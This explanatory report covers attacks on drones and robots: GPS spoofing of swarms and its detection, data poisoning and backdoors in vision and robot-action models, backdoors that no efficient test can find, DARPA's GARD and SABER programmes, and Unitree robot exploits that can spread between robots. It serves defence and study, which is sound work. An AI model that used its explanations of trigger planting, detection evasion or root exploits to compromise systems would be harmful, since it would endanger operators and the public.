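
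Twenty centimetres is less than the 30-centimetre error the researchers assumed for each range measurement. The test combines measurements from 16 drones and up to eight satellites over 10 seconds. In simulations with the transmitters 5 kilometres away and the swarm flying straight, it detected the attack in 13 to 60 percent of these 10-second periods. The distance check that Tibaldo and colleagues had proposed as a countermeasure detected it in at most 5 percent.

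When the swarm turned in formation, the new test detected every attack, as long as the receivers measured the Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion) very precisely. In a turn, drones on opposite sides of the swarm move at different velocities, which makes the nearby transmitters easier to distinguish from satellites.

An attacker can respond by moving the transmitters further away. With a swarm 90 metres wide in straight flight, the test detects fewer than half of the attacks once the transmitters are more than about 3 to 6 kilometres away. For a swarm 300 metres wide, that distance is 42 to 65 kilometres. When receiver errors persist for several seconds, as real ones may, detection in straight flight drops to 12 percent or less, so the drones would have to turn while they run the test.

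This makes a hidden shift harder to carry out than the August results suggest. However, the new test shows only that a transmitter is nearby, not how far the swarm has moved.

### Correcting the swarm with anchors

A swarm needs an anchor to find its true position. An anchor is a position reference that does not depend on satellite signals, such as a radio beacon or a recognised landmark.

In the three-drone example, the middle drone reports 10 metres but is really at 5. If it recognises a landmark that places it at 5, the false offset must be 5 metres. The other two drones' reports are wrong by the same amount, so they need no anchors of their own, and subtracting 5 metres from each report gives their true positions, −5 and 15.

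Real formations are not confined to a line, and Park and Yoo fit the whole shape at once. Their software uses the measured distances to reconstruct the formation, which could still be anywhere and face any direction. It then moves and turns the reconstructed shape until the drones with anchors are where those anchors place them. One anchor is enough to detect a common shift, and two also fix the direction. Full recovery requires three anchors that are not in a line, because a formation and its mirror image have the same distances.

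### The slowest shift an anchor can reveal

Anchors have errors too. If a camera's map matching slowly drifts, the gap between satellite and anchor positions grows without any attack. The alarm threshold has to allow for this drift, so an attacker can introduce some position error without triggering the alarm, and Park and Yoo calculate how much.

Let γ be the fastest rate at which the anchor can drift, *T* the length of the observation, *t*ₛ the time at which the attack begins, and *v* the speed at which the attacker shifts the satellite positions. By the end of a normal observation, drift alone can open a gap of γ*T*, so the threshold must be at least that large. In the worst case for the defender, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides part of it. The gap at the end is then *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − γ*T*. Setting this equal to γ*T* gives the slowest shift that the detector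 can catch:

*v*\* = 2γ / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

Random errors in the anchor's readings raise the limit further, so in practice a noise floor has to be added to the formula. In the simulations, the attack began a quarter of the way through, which makes the formula 2.67γ. The researchers varied the drift rate and found that the measured limit fitted

*v*\* = 2.66γ + 1.3

in centimetres a second, where 1.3 is the noise floor. With an anchor that drifts by 1 centimetre a second, *v*\* is therefore about 4 centimetres a second. In an observation of 80 seconds with the attack starting after 20, a shift just below this limit moves the swarm by 2.4 metres.

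The measured slope agrees well with the theory, but it was measured at only five drift rates, and the noise floor applies to one assumed level of anchor error. A fixed beacon that does not drift would lower the limit to the noise floor. The formula also assumes that the attacker shifts positions at a constant speed. In one test, an attack that started gently and accelerated took 33.4 seconds to detect instead of 5.9.

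### Recovery in simulation

The main recovery test used eight simulated drones running ArduPilot's real flight software, four of which had anchors. A common shift of 20 centimetres a second moved the swarm about 10.1 metres off course, and no built-in alarm went off in any of the 20 runs. The recovery software then located the drones without anchors with a median error of 0.39 metres, and those with anchors with a median error of 0.33 metres.

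Park and Yoo generated the measured distances and most of the anchor readings by adding errors to the true positions, so the accuracy depends heavily on the errors they chose. In a more realistic version, four drones found their positions from computer-generated camera images of coloured landmarks. The drones without anchors were accurate to 7.1 centimetres after a 3.2-metre shift, but there were only five runs and the landmarks were always in view.

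All the results in Park and Yoo's two papers come from simulation, without radio transmissions or real aircraft. They next plan to feed recorded and counterfeit signals by cable into the receivers of a swarm on the ground.

### How anchors fail

The August paper also tested conditions in which anchors stop helping:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack, at about half its speed | A detector that looks only at the current gap goes from catching every attack to catching none |
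| The camera loses sight of its landmarks | The position error is about 6 centimetres up to a boundary at about 4 metres, then rises sharply |
| Several anchors fail together | Detection falls from 100 to 17 percent when the rate of joint failure is 10 percent |
| The swarm grows but still has only three anchors | The error for distant drones rises from 14.5 metres with 16 drones to 37.2 metres with 128 |

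Software can often solve the first problem by tracking the gap over time. Slow drift produces a smooth line, and an attack that begins later puts a bend in it. With at least 10 seconds of data from before the attack, Park and Yoo's software estimated the attack's start time to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average. If the attack and the drift begin together and grow in the same way, there is no bend, and the software cannot tell them apart.

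Joint failure is more worrying because adding more anchors of the same kind does not solve it. If every drone compares its camera pictures with the same faulty map, all the anchors can be wrong by the same amount, and the swarm again agrees on a false position. Park and Yoo found that adding one anchor of a different kind let their software tell a GPS attack from a shared anchor fault in all 40 trials. A swarm could, for example, combine cameras with radio beacons.

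### Excluding anchors that lie

An attacker may also take over some of the drones with anchors and make them report false positions. An ordinary method fits all the anchors at once, so large errors in a few of them can shift the estimated position of the whole swarm.

To prevent this, Park and Yoo use a method called RANSAC. Their software takes every possible group of three anchors, fits the formation to it, and counts how many anchors match the result to within 1.5 metres. It keeps the fit that the most anchors match, then recalculates the position using only those anchors. Anchors with accurate reports tend to match the same fit, while a false report that contradicts the measured distances does not.

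In flight-software simulations, RANSAC's median recovery error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors sent false data. It rose to 2.27 metres when half did, because the accurate anchors were no longer a majority. In a simpler simulation with a quarter of the anchors sending false data, the error was 5.4 metres with an ordinary fit and 0.76 metres with RANSAC.

The number of anchors needed to exclude *f* liars is

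*m* ≥ max(2*f* + 1, *f* + 3)

The first term ensures an honest majority, and the second leaves at least three honest anchors, which must not be in a straight line. Four anchors can tolerate one dishonest anchor, and five can tolerate two. Adding anchors also increases the number of groups to test. With 64 drones, each recovery took 139 milliseconds on one processor core, too slow for the intended ten updates a second.

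This protection covers only false anchor positions. A fully Byzantine member, such as a captured drone, could also falsify distances, for example by delaying its radio replies so that it seems further away. Park and Yoo assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the distance measurements or the computer that combines them. A drone with altered software could break the first assumption, and if it also does the calculation, it could give the whole swarm a false position directly.

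## Poisoned training data in a shared vision model

Spoofed signals, printed patterns and written signs deceive a vehicle while it is operating. An attacker can also act months earlier by corrupting the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning. Suppose a company trains one detector to find vehicles in aerial pictures and copies it to 1,000 drones. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in that detector, all 1,000 drones carry it, and anyone who knows the trigger can use it on any of them.

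The umbrella pattern exploited errors that trackers make even when trained on clean data, so the researchers had to search for a pattern that worked. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger and then trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be as ordinary as a yellow sticker.

### How a model learns a trigger

Training software gives the model a picture, compares the output with a human-supplied label, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the difference. To poison the data, an attacker adds pictures with a small mark and a false label, for example trucks with a yellow square and the label "no vehicle". The software trains the model on these examples like any others. Because the square appears in all of them and almost nowhere else, relying on it is the easiest way to fit the false labels while still fitting the correct ones.

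In simplified form, the detector's score for "truck" becomes

*s* = *e* − *k* × *g*

Here *e* is the evidence from features such as wheels and outline, *g* is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise, and *k* is a weight that the model learned from the poisoned examples. Suppose the detector reports a truck when *s* is above 0.5. With *e* at 0.9 and *k* at 2, an ordinary truck scores 0.9 and a truck with the square scores −1.1.

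The owner then tests the detector on new pictures. None of them contains the square, so *g* is 0 and *k* does not affect the score. Adding more test pictures hardly helps. If one natural picture in a million contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 pictures has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and a single error among 10,000 would not cause concern.

### Street signs with a yellow square

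In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tried this on a model that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner. The model's error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99 percent of pictures with the trigger. The attack worked even when these pictures made up 10 percent of the training data.

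They then poisoned an object detector trained on 8,612 pictures of American roads. The false examples were pictures of stop signs with a mark about the size of a Post-it note, labeled in the training data as "speed limit". They do not say what share of the training data was poisoned in this test.

| Trigger | Average accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no trigger | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
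|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracy figures would pass most acceptance tests. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, so an owner who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, though only if they had an honestly trained model for comparison.

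Finally, the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This is one photograph, but it shows that a trigger pasted digitally into training pictures can also work as a real object.

### Objects that vanish

A detector outputs boxes as well as labels, which gives an attacker more to corrupt. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) showed that a trigger can create a false object, change the label of an object beside it, change the labels of everything in the picture, or make an object disappear. An army would probably fear the last effect most, because if a drone never reports a tank, its operator has no detection to check.

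An attacker can teach a detector to miss objects by putting a trigger pattern on them in the training pictures and removing their bounding boxes. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes such an attack, which changes only the pictures and their annotations, not the training software. The researchers also printed the trigger and stuck it on real objects, including scissors and a mobile phone.

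There is less evidence for aerial systems. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reviews attacks on models that classify whole satellite or aerial pictures by land use. One attack filtered the trigger so that a person looking through the poisoned pictures would not see it. Another study planted a backdoor in software that decides which calculations a group of drones should send to other computers, and the backdoor cut the software's performance by about half. Neither attack used a printed trigger seen from a flying drone.

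To work from a distance, such a trigger would have to be large enough to be conspicuous. With the camera from the umbrella example, whose constant *f* is 1,000, a Post-it 7.6 centimetres wide covers less than one pixel from 100 metres. To cover 20 pixels at that distance, the trigger would have to be 2 metres wide, about the width of a truck's roof.

### Robot models that output movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Almost all the published backdoors in such models concern robot arms.

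The attack in *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that the owner pays a dishonest outside firm to train the model. The firm first adjusts the part of the model that converts pictures into internal numbers. Ordinary pictures still produce almost the same numbers as in an untampered copy, but pictures with the trigger produce very different ones. The firm then freezes this part and trains the rest on clean data only. The rest never learns how to handle the numbers the trigger produces, so the robot arm moves erratically when the trigger appears.

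The researchers tested this on OpenVLA, a public model, in four sets of simulated tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the arm completed.

| Trigger | Honest model, no trigger | Honest model, trigger in view | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of pixels | 97 | 97 | 96 | 0 |
| Red mug | 98 | 95 | 97 | 1 |
| Red stick | 97 | 96 | 95 | 1 |

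The unpoisoned model's results with the mug in view show that the mug alone does not cause the arm to fail. The attack makes the arm fail but does not make it perform an action the attacker has chosen.

Because the attacker controls the whole training process, the study does not specify what share of the data is poisoned. The researchers also tried ordinary poisoning, mixing in examples that paired pictures containing the trigger with random movements. The resulting model failed every task with or without the trigger, so any owner would have rejected it. That failure probably had more to do with the random movements than with poisoning in general. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes poisoned demonstrations that show a complete sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, with a trigger in both the picture and the instruction. Its tests included physical robots.

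Later attacks are harder to notice. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger, so neither a camera nor a bystander would see anything unusual. They report success rates above 90 percent on five models and five real-world tasks, with no loss of ordinary performance. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1 percent of the demonstrations outperformed earlier attacks on four models. However, the method also trains the model separately on clean and poisoned demonstrations and then merges the results, which an attacker who could only slip 1 percent of false examples into another company's data could not do.

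### Datasets, labels and downloaded models

Developers rarely collect all their training data themselves. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the dataset's creators have checked it. Developers can detect the change if the list includes a checksum for each picture (a short number computed from the file) and they compare the checksums after downloading.

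Companies often pay outside workers to label pictures, and a dishonest worker can supply false labels. If 1 percent of the labels in a set of 100,000 pictures are false, an owner who rechecks 300 pictures at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label. If only 0.1 percent are false, the owner has to recheck about 3,000 pictures for the same chance. Honest workers also make mistakes, so one wrong label doesn't prove tampering, but several wrong labels on pictures with the same mark would be strong evidence of it.

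An enemy can also poison battlefield footage without hacking anything. He could paint a white stripe on unarmed lorries for several months, so that drones film them and labellers correctly mark them as unarmed. A model retrained on this footage may learn that a stripe means "unarmed", and he can then paint the stripe on an armed vehicle. Bastian (2025), who manages the SABER programme for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, lists eight points at which an enemy could attack a military vision system in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Manipulation of the environment is first on the list.

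If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, an owner who has recorded who supplied and labelled each picture can delete that supplier's pictures and retrain the model. These records would not expose the striped lorries, because every picture is genuine and every label is correct. To find that problem, the owner could add stripes to pictures of armed vehicles and see whether the model's answers change.

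Downloading a finished model and adapting it saves even more work than downloading data, and the backdoor can survive the adaptation. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned detector of American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. On images without the trigger, the new model was 74.9 percent accurate, slightly better than one adapted from a clean detector. On images with the trigger, it was 61.6 percent accurate, compared with 70.2 percent for the clean version. The attacker could lower this to 45.1 percent by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing over the model, but this also reduced accuracy on images without the trigger to 68.3 percent.

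Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained such models and found that an attacker often had a chance to substitute a bad one. A checksum can confirm that the publisher released the file, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. Military developers also start from public models, as Scaleout did for its strike drone, although nothing suggests that the public model's weights contain a backdoor.

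### Fleets that learn together

Vehicles can also improve a shared model through federated learning. Each vehicle trains its own copy on the data it has collected and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages these changes, adds the result to the shared model and distributes the new version. Scaleout's system of updates from frontline devices uses a similar approach.

The pictures stay on the vehicles, so nobody at the server can check them for false labels, and whoever captures a drone can make it send any changes to the model. Suppose ten drones each send a change to the same weight. Nine work normally and send values spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30, with an average of 0.20, while the captured one sends 10. The average of all ten is 1.18, almost six times what it would be without the captured drone.

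Robust averaging limits the influence of any one member. For example, a server can use the median, the middle value when the changes are sorted. Here the median is about 0.21, so the captured drone has had very little effect. But the drone could produce the same median by sending 0.30, which an honest drone also sent, and it could do this in every round. This resembles the slow drift that gets past a Kalman filter. If the weight affects ordinary detection, honest drones will tend to correct the error in later rounds. They are much less likely to correct a weight that matters only when the trigger is present, because they never see the trigger.

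A stricter rule would also reject some useful changes. If only one drone has flown over fresh snow, the changes it sends will be unusual too, and a server that discards them loses what the drone learned about snow.

Gu and colleagues cite only one result on collaborative learning, in which Shen and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training data and made the model misclassify a chosen class 99 percent of the time. That attack had no trigger, so an ordinary test would probably have exposed it.

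### Whether any of this has happened in the field

The Post-it photograph and the tests on physical robots show that these backdoors can work in the real world. In each case, though, the researchers poisoned their own model rather than getting false data past another organisation's checks. None of these studies reports a backdoor in an unmanned system in service.

DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, lists poisoning among several "theoretical" attacks on AI that "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This does not prove that nobody has tried. When a detector misses one marked vehicle, the failure looks like an ordinary error, and an army that discovered a backdoor would have good reason not to announce it.

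### Searching for a backdoor and removing it

The owner of a suspect model can search for the trigger. For each label, software computes the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to most clean pictures. Models without a backdoor have such patches too, but a backdoor makes the patch for its target label smaller. If nine labels need a patch that covers about 10 percent of the picture and the tenth needs only 1 percent, the tenth may be the target of a backdoor.

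The search finds only the kind of trigger it was designed to find. A search for small patches would probably miss the trigger in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024), which is a faint image as large as the whole picture, and would certainly miss a trigger that consists of a robot arm's starting position.

Software can record how strongly each neuron in a model responds. In the poisoned sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present. An owner who has the training data can use such differences to look for poisoned pictures without knowing the trigger. The owner runs all the pictures labelled "speed limit" through the model and looks for a group that produces a different pattern of responses from the rest. These may be mislabelled stop signs that the model recognises by their yellow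 squares.

If a defender has only the model and some clean pictures, the trigger's neurons appear idle. He can prune the model by removing neurons that rarely respond, then retrain it briefly to recover any lost accuracy. That might well have worked on the sign detector, where the other neurons did not react to the trigger. It is riskier for a drone, because a neuron that is idle in summer pictures may be the one that recognises vehicles in snow. An attacker who controls the training can also make the trigger depend on neurons that the model needs for ordinary pictures.

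Retraining alone does not reliably remove a backdoor, as the Swedish signs showed. The backdoor in *BadVLA* also remained after further training, and neither compressing the model's input nor adding random noise stopped it. Training a new model from scratch removes a backdoor only if the owner has found and deleted the poisoned data.

A defence can also check each picture during operation. Detector Cleanse, built by Chan and colleagues, does this using entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is between labels. The general idea is that mixing other images into an ordinary object makes the model less sure what it is, whereas a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. An unusually steady answer therefore suggests a trigger. This makes sense for false or mislabelled objects, but it is less clear how it would help when the detector has not reported the object, since there is no answer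 to examine.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for traces that a backdoor might leave. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves no traces a practical test would find.

The first construction uses digital signatures, which also protect drone messages against forgery. The trainer starts with an honest model and adds a part that reads certain fine details of each input as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the trainer's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model. Only the trainer has the key needed to make valid signatures, so a tester is extremely unlikely to find an input that triggers the backdoor by trial and error. This works for any model, but the proof assumes that the tester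 can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who examined the model's structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second construction resists detection even by a tester who has the weights, the structure and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method draws. The proof for this construction covers a narrower class of models, which pass their inputs through randomly chosen calculations and learn only how to combine the results. A typical drone detector learns most of its calculations from data, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

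Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. These assumptions are standard in cryptography, and although nobody has proved them, much of the world's secure communication already relies on them.

These results have two further limits for drones. Both constructions need a dishonest trainer, so they do not cover an attacker who can only add false pictures to a dataset. The first also needs a trigger that changes the digital data exactly. A camera on a moving drone would probably not reproduce a printed signature accurately enough, so the attacker might need access to the picture data inside the vehicle. The paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is therefore correct for the worst case, but the yellow square is a much easier case, and the methods above have a fair chance against it.

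The proof rules out a general certificate that a model has no backdoor, so an owner who buys a model from a stranger cannot establish by testing alone that it has none. He can instead train the model himself, or compare its output with that of a second model built by an unconnected developer from different data. To defeat the comparison, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in both models.

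### GARD's tools

DARPA's first programme in this area was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It aimed at defences that work against broad classes of attack, because existing ones tended to work against only one. The programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists four products that anyone can use:

- Armory, a platform for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences
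- APRICOT, a set of pictures for studying printed patches in real scenes
- a collection of teaching examples from Google Research that represent common ideas for defences

Most of this work concerns patterns that fool a model trained on clean data. The toolbox also covers poisoning, according to DARPA (2021), and was first developed outside the programme.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his remarks, which include no measurements. It adds that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. The tools let a developer test a defence against known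 attacks, but they can't show that a particular model is free of backdoors.

### What SABER has published

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to find out how well such attacks work on real military vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), released when the agency began soliciting proposals, says that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and knew how the AI worked.

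The programme is forming a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack two systems. The team will try to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across country, and to make a drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission that it must complete without human control. Each series of exercises lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

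*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The goal is to raise *R* by 40 percent by the fourth experiment. If the weights are equal, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed, with *T* at 0.4 and *C* at 0.3, gives an *R* of 2.5. Halving the time and cost raises *R* to about 3.5, which meets the goal even though the attack slows the vehicle no further. A higher *R* therefore doesn't distinguish attacks that have become easier from attacks that have become more harmful.

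In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), an applicant asked whether the vehicles' developers would retrain their models on the red team's poisoned data. DARPA did not guarantee this but replied that "we will test poisoned data pipelines". It also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the target, which should help to show how much an attack depends on that knowledge.

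It is less clear how to test for poisoning much earlier, in the enormous datasets used to train general-purpose models. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise leading AI companies' models, but does not specify how they should test the poisoning of such data. SABER avoids this difficulty by focusing on small models that recognise and classify things.

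Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under the programme in February. Despite that headline, DARPA says the programme assesses vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense", though the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

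DARPA has published SABER's plans, rules and measures of success, but no results from the exercises, which is not surprising given the schedule. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercises and nine more before the drone exercises. Counting from the February award, the drone exercises would not start until about March 2027. Participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so civilian drone makers may never see the detailed results.

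## Compromised firmware and robots that infect each other

Someone who controls a drone's firmware can replace its vision model, state estimator and motor controls together, whereas a backdoor in the vision model changes only what the drone recognises. An intruder on an update server might replace all three on every vehicle that downloads from it. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, could do the same to any vulnerable robot within radio range of an infected one. In July 2025 intruders broke into the servers that supply firmware for Russian military drones, though they apparently did not alter the firmware. A year later a researcher made one humanoid robot infect another.

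### The "1001" firmware

Both armies in Ukraine fly consumer drones made by DJI, although the Chinese company opposes military use and has stopped selling to either country. In the summer of 2023, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", altered firmware for the DJI Mavic 3, and later adapted it to other models. The cybersecurity analyst Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that 1001 turns off the identification signal that detectors use to find DJI drones, removes limits on height, distance and restricted zones, and allows flight without GPS to avoid spoofing. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that it lets drones use larger batteries. Once a drone has 1001, its owner can't restore the original firmware.

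The group does not publish the 1001 firmware. Owners take their drones to a service centre, where staff install 1001 from a laptop, called a terminal, that the group supplies. The terminals apparently receive new versions from the group's servers. Shakirov thinks the group chose this arrangement to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukraine. By August 2024, more than 400 centres offered the service.

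The intruders got into the servers, put a false message on the terminals' screens and then shut the servers down. The group told the centres to stop using their terminals in case the intruders could still reach them. It called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low", and later said it had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

The known harm is therefore an interruption to conversions. The group claimed to have converted 100,000 drones by August 2024 and about 200,000 by March 2025, and its service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov estimates from these figures that each day without terminals delayed 500 to 560 conversions. The defence analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier claim of 90,000 as unverifiable. The totals also count conversions rather than drones still flying, and the war destroys many drones.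 The shutdown would not have grounded drones that already had the firmware, and other conversion software was available.

Nobody had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote. He thinks Ukrainian intelligence is a reasonable guess, partly because Ukraine's military intelligence agency and a volunteer group had both claimed a similar attack in February 2024. The earlier attack stopped users of another Russian project from updating their drone controllers.

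### What the same access might have allowed

The intruders sent the terminals a false message, but that doesn't prove they could have replaced the firmware. If a terminal installs whatever the server sends, they could have supplied a version that, for example, reveals the operator's position or stops the motors on a chosen date. If the terminal first checks the file against a key that the server doesn't hold, they could only have withheld updates. Shakirov does not say whether the terminals make this check.

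Even a malicious version would have spread slowly, because a drone receives new firmware only when someone brings it to a service centre. At 560 conversions a day, it would have reached about 3,900 drones in a week, less than 2 percent of the claimed total. To corrupt most of the fleet, the intruders would have had to stay hidden for many months, but they announced themselves on every screen. This makes tampering unlikely but still possible, because the group checked only one week of installations and could have missed an earlier change.

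Later that month, Ukrainian military intelligence and two hacker groups claimed to have stolen and destroyed design documents and source code at Gaskar Group, a Russian drone manufacturer. The reported attack was on company data, with no sign of altered firmware. The Record could not verify the claims (*Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier*, 2025), and Gaskar said it was working normally.

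### UniPwn and the shared key

The Chinese company Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots at prices that universities and police forces can afford. To connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, the owner sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that uses this setup procedure to take complete control of the robot. It worked on the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

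IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) attributes the attack to three errors. The robots encrypt their setup messages, but every unit has the same built-in key, which Makris had already published in July. The robot also authenticates anyone who encrypts one fixed word with that key. Finally, it copies the network name and password into a system command without checking them for anything else, so an attacker can hide a command there. The robot runs that command as root, the account with unrestricted control of the computer.

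An infected robot could use its own Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots nearby and attack them in the same way. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said that a real attacker could install a program that starts when the robot does, sends out data and blocks new firmware. He was particularly concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2.

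One attack worked on four product lines because they share software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to a single codebase. This is a common-mode failure, as described in the first section. Yet Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) likewise found two layers of encryption and a careful hierarchy of services alongside the serious flaws. Despite these protections, an attacker could get in through the Wi-Fi setup alone.

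*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, finds large differences in security between manufacturers and singles out Unitree for flaws that affect its entire fleet. Unitree may stand out partly because it gets more scrutiny. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable.

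Unitree handled the disclosure badly. The researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), by the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), Unitree replied in July that a fix might take years, then stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the vulnerability.

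### UniBLEed, a year later

On 27 August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two new ways to gain root control of the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid that owners can program. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that they work on firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and that he reproduced them on four robots. AHA! had listed G1 versions up to 1.4.4 as vulnerable to UniPwn. Laflamme needed a key specific to each robot, so Unitree had probably replaced the shared key after those versions.

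Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains how the Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, obtained that key. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy from the robot without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it, but the service did so for anyone with a free account and never checked who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could use the Wi-Fi setup to make the robot join his own network.

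He still needed root control. The setup software reserved a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but did not enforce the limit, so an overlong message overwrote the memory beside it and made the robot run his command. To make this reliable, he used a second flaw, in a service that lets owners upload documents for the robot's chatbot. The service did not check where it was saving uploaded files. That flaw could also, by itself, give root control to an attacker on the robot's network.

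The computer Laflamme took over controls the G1's motors, camera and speaker. He points out that an intruder could replace the vision models or switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds. He also used one infected G1 to infect another in the same room. This was the only test of the worm, so it doesn't show how far an infection would spread.

Unitree responded much better this time, adding the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before publication, and paying Laflamme at least $5,000. But on 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware release fixed the flaws in the robot itself. In December, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from the small news site Modern Robotics, reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack. Laflamme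 had not checked this, so owners should probably install the update but not rely on it completely.

The cloud fix stops an attacker from requesting a stranger's key, but not from using one he obtained before July. Unitree would have to give the robots new keys to prevent that.

### How far a worm could travel

Suppose an infected robot comes within range of *m* others before someone switches it off, that a share *u* of those are vulnerable, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. On average it infects

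*R* = *m* × *u* × *s*

other robots. If *m* is 3 and *s* is 0.8, a fleet with no fixes has an *R* of 2.4, and the infection will usually grow until it runs out of robots. If 60 percent of the fleet has a fix, *u* is 0.4 and *R* is 0.96. Each infected robot then fails to replace itself on average, and the outbreak dies out. The average size of an outbreak that starts with one robot is 1 / (1 − *R*), or 25 robots in this case. With 80 percent fixed, it is about two.

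A fleet therefore gets some protection well before every robot has the update, if the updates arrive. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference confirmed fixes for only 127 of 255 recorded robot flaws, according to Modern Robotics. Some of the others may also have fixes.

How far an infection spreads depends as much on how close the robots are to each other as on whether they are patched. Forty robots in one warehouse could infect each other within Bluetooth range, but an infection could spread between robots in separate laboratories only if someone moved them closer together. AHA! imagines an attacker taking over a robot at a hostage scene or during bomb disposal and walking it towards other robots.

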